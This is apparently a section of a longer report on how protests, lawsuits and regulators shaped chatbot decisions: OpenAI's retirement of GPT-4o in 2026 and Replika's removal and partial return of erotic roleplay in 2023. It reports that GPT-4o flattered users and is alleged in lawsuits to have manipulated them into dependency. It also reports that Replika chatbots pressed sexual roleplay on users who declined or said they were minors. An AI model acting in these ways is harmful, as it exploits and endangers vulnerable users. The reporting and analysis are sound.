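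Such protection works only as long as the commercial calculation favours it, and it covers only companies with a reputation to lose. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expected smaller and less corporate firms to supply what the large ones would not. A reader who commented on Simo's essay defended permissive chatbots on similar grounds, warning that less scrupulous companies would meet the demand if careful ones refused. Users who want erotica can go elsewhere, and they may end up with a product whose makers have no expert council.

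### No revival by September 2026

OpenAI described the mode as on hold pending research, which left open the possibility of returning to it. By September 2026 it had still set no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column.

Meanwhile, in August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate product meant to avoid talk of sex and suicide (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*). The company also needs to keep teenagers in a restricted version before it can offer adults a looser one. Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that its guardrails were not working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

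## Why protest did not save GPT-4o in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In August 2025 a protest had persuaded Sam Altman, within about a day, to promise the model's return for paying subscribers. The protest against the 2026 removal was larger and better organised, but OpenAI still retired the model on schedule.

### What OpenAI removed and what it kept

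OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, on the same day it had already scheduled the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 for removal. It gave a long explanation only for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

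Business customers got more time than individual subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task. These customers had 64 days from the announcement, and individual subscribers had 15.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but not the version that subscribers knew. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had emailed developers in November 2025 to say it would withdraw "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, in mid-February. OpenAI withdrew it on 17 February. Wu notes that the newest fixed version still on sale dates from November 2024, so it is older than the GPT-4o that subscribers had been using since spring 2025. This was a setback for users who were trying to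 recreate the model at home through the API, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

### A louder protest than in August

Wu's study, published in August 2026, covers the whole #keep4o campaign. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts per account. Posting spiked in August 2025, rose quickly again after the January announcement, and reached its highest level around the retirement. OpenAI did not give way even then, so the volume of protest alone did not decide the outcome.

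The comparison understates the anger of August 2025, because the hashtag was new then and many of the complaints appeared on Reddit. Many who complained that month were not particularly attached to GPT-4o and were annoyed mainly by GPT-5's faulty launch. By February, only GPT-4o's supporters still had a grievance.

Wu used GPT-4o mini to categorize the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret, and a post could fall into two categories. About 40% of these posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

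| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its way of talking and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help with work, study or creative projects | 11.4% |

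Wu coded the demands on OpenAI separately. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted the company to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In 21%, users objected to changes in how the model behaved, such as those caused by the router, and in 20% they wanted more control over which model they used. About 12% included a request for proper notice or an adequate replacement, and only 1% included a request for compensation or a similar remedy.

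Restoring the model would have satisfied only some of the protesters. Wu counted 5,132 posts that asked only for access and 15,947 that made only other demands. In August 2025, by contrast, Altman had been able to satisfy many people by putting GPT-4o back on the model menu.

These percentages are approximate. Wu, an independent researcher, searched for a single hashtag, left out replies and reposts, and could not recover deleted posts. The checks on the coding are also unfinished. Five language models and one human agreed moderately to well on the six main reasons, with scores from 0.61 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but Wu has not yet published a similar check for the demands. The sample consists of campaigners, so it cannot show what most GPT-4o users thought.

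The #keep4o organisers' demands were harder to meet than simply returning GPT-4o to ChatGPT's model menu. In the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), dated 10 February, they asked for access to the old models in ChatGPT, the release of the models' text-only weights so that anyone could run them, and a signed apology from OpenAI's leaders. They said that subscribers would otherwise cancel together on 13 February. Neither OpenAI nor the organisers have published a count of cancellations.

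When Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. He had answered similar messages in August with a promise. This time, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, he did not mention the retirement and said that relationships with chatbots were "something now we got to worry about more".

### What "0.1% of users" means

OpenAI did not say which group of users its 0.1% figure was a share of. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. The #keep4o movement assumed it referred to OpenAI's whole user base of roughly 800 million, which would mean about 800,000 people.

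| Base for the 0.1% | Size of the base | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Their monthly fees at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate of daily users | 100 million | 100,000 | $2 million |
| A higher daily figure, for illustration | 300 million | 300,000 | $6 million |
| Weekly users | 800 million | 800,000 | $16 million |

The lowest estimate is probably too low, since it implies that only one in eight of ChatGPT's weekly users opened it on a given day. The income at risk ranges from $24 million to $192 million a year depending on the base used, assuming that all of these people paid for Plus and cancelled.

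The movement mainly objected that the usage percentage was based on all users, including free users, who had lost access to GPT-4o in August. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in twenty ChatGPT users paid. If GPT-4o's users were 0.1% of all users, they were 2% of those who could choose the model. If one in ten paid, they were 1%. The total number of users does not affect these shares.

The published figure therefore made GPT-4o look less popular than it was among subscribers. But the movement went too far in calling the statistic "manufactured", because a share of 1% or 2% is still small, and GPT-4o had been on every paying customer's main menu since 12 August.

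A daily count also misses occasional users. Someone who used GPT-4o once a week would be counted on only one day in seven, so the number who used it in a month may have been several times higher. The important number for OpenAI, though, was how many people would leave without GPT-4o, and no published figure measures that.

### Few users, warmer successors and the cost of old models

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it, which fits Altman's warning in August that usage would determine how long the company supported the model. Low usage also explains why OpenAI could ignore the protest. In August it had taken the default model away from everyone at once, but the February retirement disappointed only a small group of subscribers.

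The removal of other models supports this explanation too. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, and neither had a comparable following, which makes the decision look partly like routine clearing of the menu. That also accounts for the timing, since OpenAI had told subscribers in November that they could keep GPT-5 for three months, and that period ended at about the same time. The movement found the timing suspicious, and its press release pointed out that Senator Elizabeth Warren had given OpenAI until 13 February to answer questions about its finances.

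The claim about warmer successors is weaker. It may be true for the many subscribers who had moved to GPT-5.2 without complaint, but it did not persuade the protesters. More than a quarter of their stated reasons included the lack of an adequate replacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, which it had released as the warmer model, on 11 March. Anyone who had switched to it from GPT-4o had to switch again 26 days later.

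Old models can cost more to run than new ones. OpenAI's developer prices in late 2025 give some idea of the difference, although prices are not the same as running costs. Per million tokens, OpenAI charged $2.50 for new input to GPT-4o, $1.25 for recently processed input, and $10 for output. For GPT-5.1, it charged $1.25, $0.125 and $10.

The gap was widest in long conversations, because a chatbot usually processes the earlier messages again before each reply. Suppose a model processes 20,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 200 new ones, then writes 400. At these prices, GPT-4o's reply costs 2.5 cents for the old messages, 0.05 cents for the new ones and 0.4 cents for the answer, or 2.95 cents in total. GPT-5.1's reply costs 0.25, 0.025 and 0.4 cents, or about 0.68 cents. People who treated GPT-4o as a companion probably had many conversations like this, so at developer prices they were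 expensive customers.

Cost alone cannot explain the different outcomes. OpenAI was short of chips in August 2025 and restored GPT-4o anyway. It also kept running the model for developers after February, so the retirement did not save the whole expense. Cost probably mattered in combination with low usage, since a company has less reason to keep an expensive model for a shrinking group of users.

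### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

The most important change between the two protests was in the courts. On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accused the company of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The lawyers then asked the courts to coordinate these cases with an earlier one brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, arguing that all eight involved the same version of the same product.

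On 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request to coordinate the lawsuits. He granted it for 12 cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Raine's family had opposed it. According to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the suits, the plaintiffs all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product.

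None of the 12 suits had been filed when Altman promised on 8 August 2025 to bring GPT-4o back. By the following January, OpenAI was already defending the model in court, and each extra month it stayed in ChatGPT could have led to new claims. The plaintiffs also objected to the qualities that many protesters wanted to keep. The petition for coordination listed human-like empathy and affirming users' emotions among the design faults, while trust and emotional support were the most common reasons for keeping the model in Wu's sample.

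The movement rejected this view of the model, arguing in a press release that talk of addiction and delusion stigmatised people who used GPT-4o as an aid, especially neurodivergent people. It cited a survey of 604 users, in which 47% of those who used the model for accessibility said their therapists viewed this use positively. The campaign ran the survey itself, so it probably reached satisfied users more easily than harmed ones. The lawsuits are just as selective in the other direction, and neither they nor the survey show how often GPT-4o helped or hurt users.

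Some employees thought users' devotion to GPT-4o was a warning sign. VentureBeat reported that "roon", the OpenAI staff member who had hoped in November that the model would die soon, later apologised for the phrasing but stood by the argument. In roon's view, GPT-4o was so good at pleasing people that they had begun to resist its retirement.

The lawsuits were probably not the decisive pressure. OpenAI waited 12 weeks after the seven suits before announcing the retirement, which took effect 15 days later. The hearing on 30 January dealt with where and how the cases would proceed, and nobody was asking the judge to remove the model. OpenAI also kept a version of GPT-4o available to developers, whose apps could expose vulnerable people to it.

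OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence about whether safety played a part, because the plaintiffs would have quoted any statement that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI has since retired several newer models that were not at the centre of these lawsuits, often within months of release, so GPT-4o would probably have been retired by now without any litigation. The lawsuits may have brought the date forward, and they very likely made OpenAI less willing to reconsider once the protest began. Low usage remains the best-supported explanation for the retirement itself.

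Litigation continued after the retirement. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that about two dozen suits had been filed and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general followed in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency.

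By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make OpenAI subject to strict product liability, or a service, as the company argues. The families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

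Not all 33 suits can be about GPT-4o. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The conversations at issue happened largely in March and April, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ordinary chats, so they presumably involved a later model.

Retiring GPT-4o made ChatGPT more cautious, because GPT-4o had flattered users more than its successors did and had been slower to notice when a user was in crisis. But in announcing the retirement, OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and said it was still working on a version for adults. Eight weeks later it shelved that version's erotic mode.

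### Fifteen days and "plenty of notice"

On 12 August 2025, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days' notice, less than it had given before retiring GPT-4 in April 2025, when it had made no such promise.

| Model leaving ChatGPT | Removal date | Notice to individual subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2025 | 20 days |
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
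| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o, final removal | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 23 December 2026 | At least 29 days |

When OpenAI emailed developers in November, a company spokesperson told VentureBeat that the email concerned only the API and that OpenAI had announced no schedule for ChatGPT. Subscribers had good reason to find this reassuring. OpenAI could still say in its defence that the email was a clear hint and that Altman had always made GPT-4o's return conditional on usage.

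The movement also says that Altman told viewers of a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". It concluded that the company had deceived subscribers to keep their money through the holiday season. That would be true only if OpenAI had decided on the retirement by October, but the movement produced no evidence of this, and the company's plans could have changed in the next three months. The simpler complaint, that 15 days was not plenty of notice, does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

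### Retirements since February

OpenAI has kept retiring models, and faster. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, three months after releasing GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.5 lasted about six months. In *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, published on the Russian technology site iXBT on 17 September, Jin (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove the model on 14 October from every plan, including the business product ChatGPT Work, and from the coding agent Codex.

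*永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that users filled the comments under OpenAI's post. It also argues that newer models use more tokens thinking before they answer, so people forced off a small, dependable model can end up paying more for the same work. That argument runs against OpenAI's interest in retiring old models. OpenAI directed users of the old model to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

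Users who chose GPT-5.6 Sol soon had to move again. In late November OpenAI said it would retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December, and GPT-6.2 Sol became the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Users protested on X at losing their favourite model. Some called the replacement inferior, and one complained that "this is painful" (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

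No protest since August 2025 is known to have brought back a retired model. The outcome of the campaign for GPT-5.6 is not yet known, because the model stays in ChatGPT until 23 December. Since February, OpenAI has at least given individual subscribers longer notice before retiring models, possibly in part because of the complaints about GPT-4o, though it has not said so.

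## A regulator and paying customers: Replika's erotic roleplay, 2023

Replika is an app in which each user talks to a personalised chatbot, shown as an animated figure, that acts as a friend or partner. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017. In early February 2023, Luka stopped the chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay, which many subscribers had been paying for, without announcing the change. On 24 March it let customers who had joined before 1 February, but not later ones, switch back to the old version.

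Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had issued an order against Luka on 2 February. There is much better evidence that angry customers forced Luka to restore erotic roleplay than that the Garante forced the company to remove it.

### What Luka sold

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, originally intended the app to bring back a friend she had lost, according to Tong's March 2023 Reuters article *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* Early versions relied mostly on scripts. By 2023, AI generated 80 to 90% of the conversation.

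Replika then had 2 million users, and 250,000 of them paid. Basic chat was free. A subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.99 a year or $299.99 for life, and it let users make the chatbot their partner or spouse and talk to it by voice. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Luka took in about $2 million a month from paid features, according to a Reuters article that Lincoln Daily News ran as *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

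Kuyda told Reuters that Luka "never promised any adult content" and that customers had found ways to have conversations the app was not built for. Luka's conduct makes this hard to accept. Motherboard (2023) reported that the company advertised "NSFW" content and "spicy selfies", often to people without partners. Kuyda replied that those advertisements had run only briefly and that the pictures were not sexual because the figures were not fully naked. But Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company had embraced sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka also told the regulator in May 2023 that it had put all adult content behind a paywall.

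### The break with OpenAI

Sexual content had already troubled OpenAI, one of Luka's suppliers. In 2020 Replika ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, which it accessed through an API. The app's popularity grew rapidly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers took a closer look, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Replika had started charging for erotic messages, and distraught users were writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

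OpenAI's staff argued about Replika in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let the app use OpenAI's models, while others said adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Four years later, Altman promised erotica in ChatGPT.

It is unclear whether Luka or OpenAI ended their relationship. Luka said it had changed models to introduce features faster and control the output better, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. The article also suggested OpenAI's content rules as a possible reason. *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, dates the change to 2021 and reports that Luka's own model gave better dialogue and pleased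 users more than GPT-3 had.

Either way, Luka was running its own model by February 2023, so OpenAI's rules cannot explain the removal. The earlier episode also shows that Luka did not always reverse changes that upset users. People had been upset when it began charging for erotic messages, but it was still charging for them in 2023.

### The order from Rome

The events that led to the removal began with users complaining that Replika had become far too sexual. Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* reported in January 2023 that some had been complaining since 2021. They said the chatbot tried to start erotic roleplay after they had declined, after they had told it they were under age, or in the free version, which was not supposed to include it.

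On 2 February the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an emergency order against Luka. He could act alone because of the urgency, provided the authority's board ratified the order at its next meeting, within 30 days. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press reports of tests in which the app had given children "utterly inappropriate" replies, and app-store reviews that complained of sexual content.

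The Garante based its case on data protection law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and many companies rely on their contract with the customer. Under Italian law, children cannot enter a contract for a service like Replika, so a contract could not justify using their data. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block people who said they were minors. Luka therefore had no reliable way to separate children's data from adults', and the Garante barred it from processing the data of anyone in Italy. The Garante also objected that the privacy policy did not explain how Luka used people's data.

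The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. Disobeying it could bring criminal penalties and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. Luka's revenue was $2 million a month, so 4% of its annual revenue would have been about $1 million. The €20 million limit therefore applied, which was most of the company's annual revenue.

Luka had to stop processing Italian data immediately and had 20 days to report what it had done. Some accounts mistake the 20 days for a compliance deadline. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, for example, gives Luka until 23 February to stop processing the data. Luka complied by blocking the app and the website in Italy.

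### A filter that nobody announced

Outside Italy, users could still open the app, but if they suggested anything sexual, their chatbots might now reply "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka published no notice or patch notes about the change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*.

Sources disagree about when the change began. giovanh (2023), in *replika your money or your wife*, a blog post fiercely critical of Luka, dates the decisive change to Valentine's Day but says features had started breaking in January. De Freitas and colleagues use 3 February, but note that Luka may have adjusted the filters several times afterwards. Reuters places the change in early February, and Kuyda later called it "the February update". The main change therefore came in the first days of February, although Luka may have been testing filters before then.

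Late in January, when users worried that Luka might restrict romantic relationships, Kuyda assured them that "we're not taking anything away!" Many users then heard about the removal of erotic roleplay second-hand. *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* reports that an administrator of a Facebook group said it was "dead" and attributed this to Luka. Kuyda confirmed the change in a post on 12 February. "These filters are here to stay," she wrote, because Luka could not offer a safe product while also giving access to unfiltered models.

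The filters also caught non-sexual messages. One user of three years complained of having to check every comment to avoid triggering a scripted reply. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, told Reuters that she was "a shell of her former self". Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit kept a list of resources, including suicide hotlines, pinned for more than a week.

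People who had bought a year's subscription in January lost a feature they had paid for in February. Luka gave no automatic refunds, according to giovanh, and customers had to dispute each purchase with Apple. One user published an open letter to Kuyda, apparently the day after her post, proposing a switch for intimate conversations that adults could turn on themselves. The user argued that Luka could surely add one, since it had just shown that it could let people switch between language models. Luka did something very similar six weeks later.

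### Why Luka installed the filter

De Freitas and colleagues present the removal as Luka's response to the Italian order, and the timing fits. Luka also had some reason to fear similar action elsewhere in Europe. Robert Grosvenor, a consultant quoted by Reuters in Inquirer Technology's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, thought other European regulators were probably considering it. But the order covered only users in Italy, and Luka had already satisfied it by blocking the country. It did not require Luka to stop sexual chat with adults anywhere. If Luka had been worried only about European regulators, it could have filtered the app only in Europe.

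Kuyda told Reuters that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or pressure from investors. According to The Decoder, she said the filters had been in the works long before the ban. Users were already worried in late January, before the ban, which supports her account but also makes her reassurances at the time look misleading.

Luka gave the Garante a different impression. On 31 March, 13 days after Reuters published Kuyda's denial, the company asked the Garante to lift the ban and listed its limits on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken with regard to the order. Because Luka wanted the ban lifted, it had good reason to mention every restriction it had adopted, whatever had prompted each one. Kuyda, for her part, may have preferred to present the change to customers as a matter of principle.

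The complaints about aggressive chatbots explain the filter better. Prasashan, a news site that carried a Washington Post story, links the update to such complaints, and Kuyda acknowledged that Replikas had been escalating romantic conversations on their own. Blocking sex for everyone is a crude way to stop unwanted advances, but Luka may have had no better option if its software could not reliably distinguish willing adults from unwilling ones or from children. Some of the complaints were two years old, which weakens this explanation, but by January 2023 they were in the press, where regulators and investors could read them.

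No demand from Apple, Google or a payment company to remove erotic roleplay has come to light, although app stores and payment companies can also force a company to remove sexual content. Luka sold subscriptions through Apple and had given Replika an age rating of 17+, the highest Apple allowed. The partial return of erotic roleplay is evidence against such a demand, because a store that had objected to it in February would probably not have accepted it in March for customers with older accounts.

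Investors would have had a motive to press Replika to remove sexual content. Andrew Artz of the venture capital fund Dark Arts told Reuters that many leading funds avoid "vice" industries to protect their reputations. Reuters also reported that Character.AI, a rival, had removed pornographic content shortly before raising more than $200 million. Character.AI denied ever having supported such content. Two of Replika's board members came from venture capital firms, but neither answered questions from Reuters, and there is no direct evidence that they pressed Kuyda.

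Kuyda said Luka wanted to provide "a helpful supportive friend" and draw the line at "PG-13 romance". That may have been her sincere preference, but it does not explain why she acted in 2023. The Decoder reports that Luka had considered limiting romantic conversations around 2018 and decided against it because users said such conversations helped with loneliness and sadness.

Luka had therefore probably decided on some kind of filter before the Italian order, mainly because complaints of sexual aggression had become a public liability. The order may have led Luka to apply the filter sooner or more strictly. No internal document has emerged showing how much difference the order made.

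### Why only existing customers got the old version back

Kuyda announced the return late on Friday 24 March in a post on Facebook and Reddit. This was about seven weeks after the removal, though De Freitas and colleagues describe it as just a month. Reuters reported the terms in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (Inquirer Technology, 2023). Anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version of the chatbot, which included erotic roleplay. The current version did not change. Kuyda promised people who had signed up later a separate app for romantic relationships, which Luka would build with relationship experts and psychologists.

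| Customers | After the February changes | After 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Italy, joined before 1 February | Filtered chatbot | Choice of the filtered or the earlier version |
| Outside Italy, joined later | Filtered chatbot | Filtered chatbot, with a separate romance app promised |
| In Italy | No access | No access while the Garante's ban lasted |

Kuyda gave users' distress as the reason. She wrote that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and that the only way to make up for it was to give current users "their partners back exactly the way they were". This explains the cut-off date well, because people who joined after the filter arrived had no earlier companion to lose.

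Existing customers also had the strongest commercial grievance. They could say that Luka had sold them a feature and then removed it, while people who joined later had bought the app without it. Giving existing customers the old version probably reduced refund requests, although Luka has not published how many it received.

The cut-off, set at the day before the Garante's order, also helped Luka with the regulator. New accounts were the most likely to belong to undetected children, and a week after the announcement Luka could tell the Garante that sexual conversations were unavailable to new users. But regulatory pressure cannot explain why Luka brought anything back, because the Italian ban was still in force and removing erotic roleplay for everyone would have pleased the Garante more.

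Customers' protest was therefore the decisive pressure for bringing back erotic roleplay. Kuyda had called the filters permanent only 40 days earlier, and nothing about the older model's safety is known to have changed since. Press attention may have affected the timing, as Kuyda gave way six days after Reuters published Butterworth's story on 18 March. Luka held out much longer than OpenAI did over GPT-4o, perhaps because it had removed erotic roleplay for safety reasons, which are harder to abandon than OpenAI's wish for a simpler menu.

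Few people took up the offer at first. Kuyda said on Saturday 25 March that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. At 3%, that would be 60,000 of 2 million users, or 7,500 if she was counting only the 250,000 subscribers. She gave the figure less than a day after her post, when some customers would not yet have heard, so it is too early to show final demand. Butterworth switched early that Saturday. He was delighted to have Lily Rose back, but he worried that the developers would neglect her as an obsolete model.

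The restrictions on new customers do not seem to have hurt Luka's business. In July 2023 the company claimed 500,000 paying subscribers, twice the number it had given in March (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). That suggests many people would pay for a companion without explicit chat, but some of the new subscribers may have been free users with old accounts, who could now get the earlier version. Luka may also have counted subscribers differently each time.

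### What researchers measured

De Freitas and colleagues proposed that users suffered because they felt their original companion had gone, a perception the researchers call identity discontinuity. On this view, users reacted to a change in who the chatbot seemed to be, as well as to the loss of erotic roleplay. The researchers tested parts of this idea in five studies, one of which used posts from the weeks before and after the removal.

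The researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made on Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. They classified the posts with language software and compared those from before and after 3 February.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
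| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, compared with a one-point fall over the same weeks of 2022. A later Replika update, in June 2023, produced no such rise. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in the other 40, to losing the companion entirely.

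These figures are good evidence that the removal caused anger and distress on the forums, but a poor measure of how many users were harmed. Unhappy users have more reason to post, and even after the removal fewer than one post in a hundred mentioned mental health problems. The Italian order became public at the same time, so some of the fear and anger may have been about a possible wider ban. The data end in February, so they cannot show whether restoring the old version helped.

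To test that in an experiment, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update after which their companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected them. They also told half of the users that they could go back to the original. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the original |
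|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return reduced mourning over a cold companion by almost 12 points, just over a quarter of the increase the coldness had caused. When nothing had changed, the option slightly raised mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Luka's offer probably achieved less than the experiment suggests, since Replika users had lived with the changed companion for seven weeks before they could get the old one back. Participants also only imagined the loss, and people are not always good at predicting their own grief.

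Another experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable. Better language skills raised mourning only a little, from 13.9 to 21.4, but mourning rose to 40.0 when participants imagined that the companion could now also be in love with more than 600 other people. Users can therefore feel a loss even when the company thinks it has improved the product, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

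The other two studies are surveys of how attached users were. In one, 101 Replika users rated themselves as closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In the other, 120 users expected to mourn losing their Replika (64 out of 100) less than losing a pet (75) but more than losing a favourite brand (47). The researchers recruited the first group from Reddit forums, including one called "replika_uncensored", and the second with help from Replika's chief executive, so both samples probably contain unusually devoted users. The researchers do not claim that the samples represent the public.

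Henriksen and colleagues looked at the main Replika forum over a longer period. In May 2024 they gathered nearly 2,000 posts, half the most popular from 2023 and half new from 2024. They read 111 of these, with 4,401 comments, and grouped what people had written into themes. Users described their companions much as they would a romantic partner or a close friend, and when an update changed the chatbot, some felt betrayed or abandoned. Like the studies of #keep4o posts, this one shows what forms the harm took but not how common it was.

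Later research suggests that Replika was an early example of a wider problem. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a study that used Reddit posts over time to examine 30 disruptions to companion chatbots on several platforms. Users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where companies gave too little support through the change.

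### The fine, and what Italy got

The Garante suspended its ban on 22 June 2023 on several conditions. Luka had to show Italians an updated privacy policy before they registered, add an age check to every registration page, and stop minors who had been refused from entering a different date of birth. It also had to let users report inappropriate replies and submit a plan for keeping out under-18s. None of the conditions banned sexual content for adults.

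On 14 June, after a hearing with the Garante, Luka offered a commitment to block sexual conversations for users in Italy once the service reopened. They would get a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content, and paying by card would be a further age check. The regulator's influence on what adults could discuss with their chatbots is much clearer here than in the worldwide removal of erotic roleplay, because Luka made this concession for Italy alone, while asking the Garante to lift its ban.

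On 10 April 2025 the Garante ruled that Luka had broken the GDPR. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified its legal bases for using personal data, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had no means of checking users' ages. It did not accept Luka's claim that the mobile app already had an age gate. The Garante fined the company €5 million, a quarter of the €20 million limit, and announced the decision on 19 May (Garante, *AI*, 2025). It also found Replika's current age check deficient and gave Luka 30 days to fix it. A new investigation covers how Luka handles personal data when it trains its models.

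Luka has appealed. Its chances are hard to judge, but the Garante recently lost another case about AI. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled an order the Garante had made against OpenAI in 2024. The court ruled entirely on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Luka has also challenged the Garante's jurisdiction. In 2023 it told the authority that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge. The Garante rejected the argument because Luka had not even provided the Dutch company's name.

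## Public scandal, lawsuits and regulators: Gemini, Character.AI and Grok

Replika's paying customers won back part of what they had lost. Much of the pressure on Google over Gemini, on Character.AI and on xAI over Grok came from people who were not customers, including politicians, bereaved parents, regulators and women whose photographs strangers had altered.

### Gemini's pictures of people

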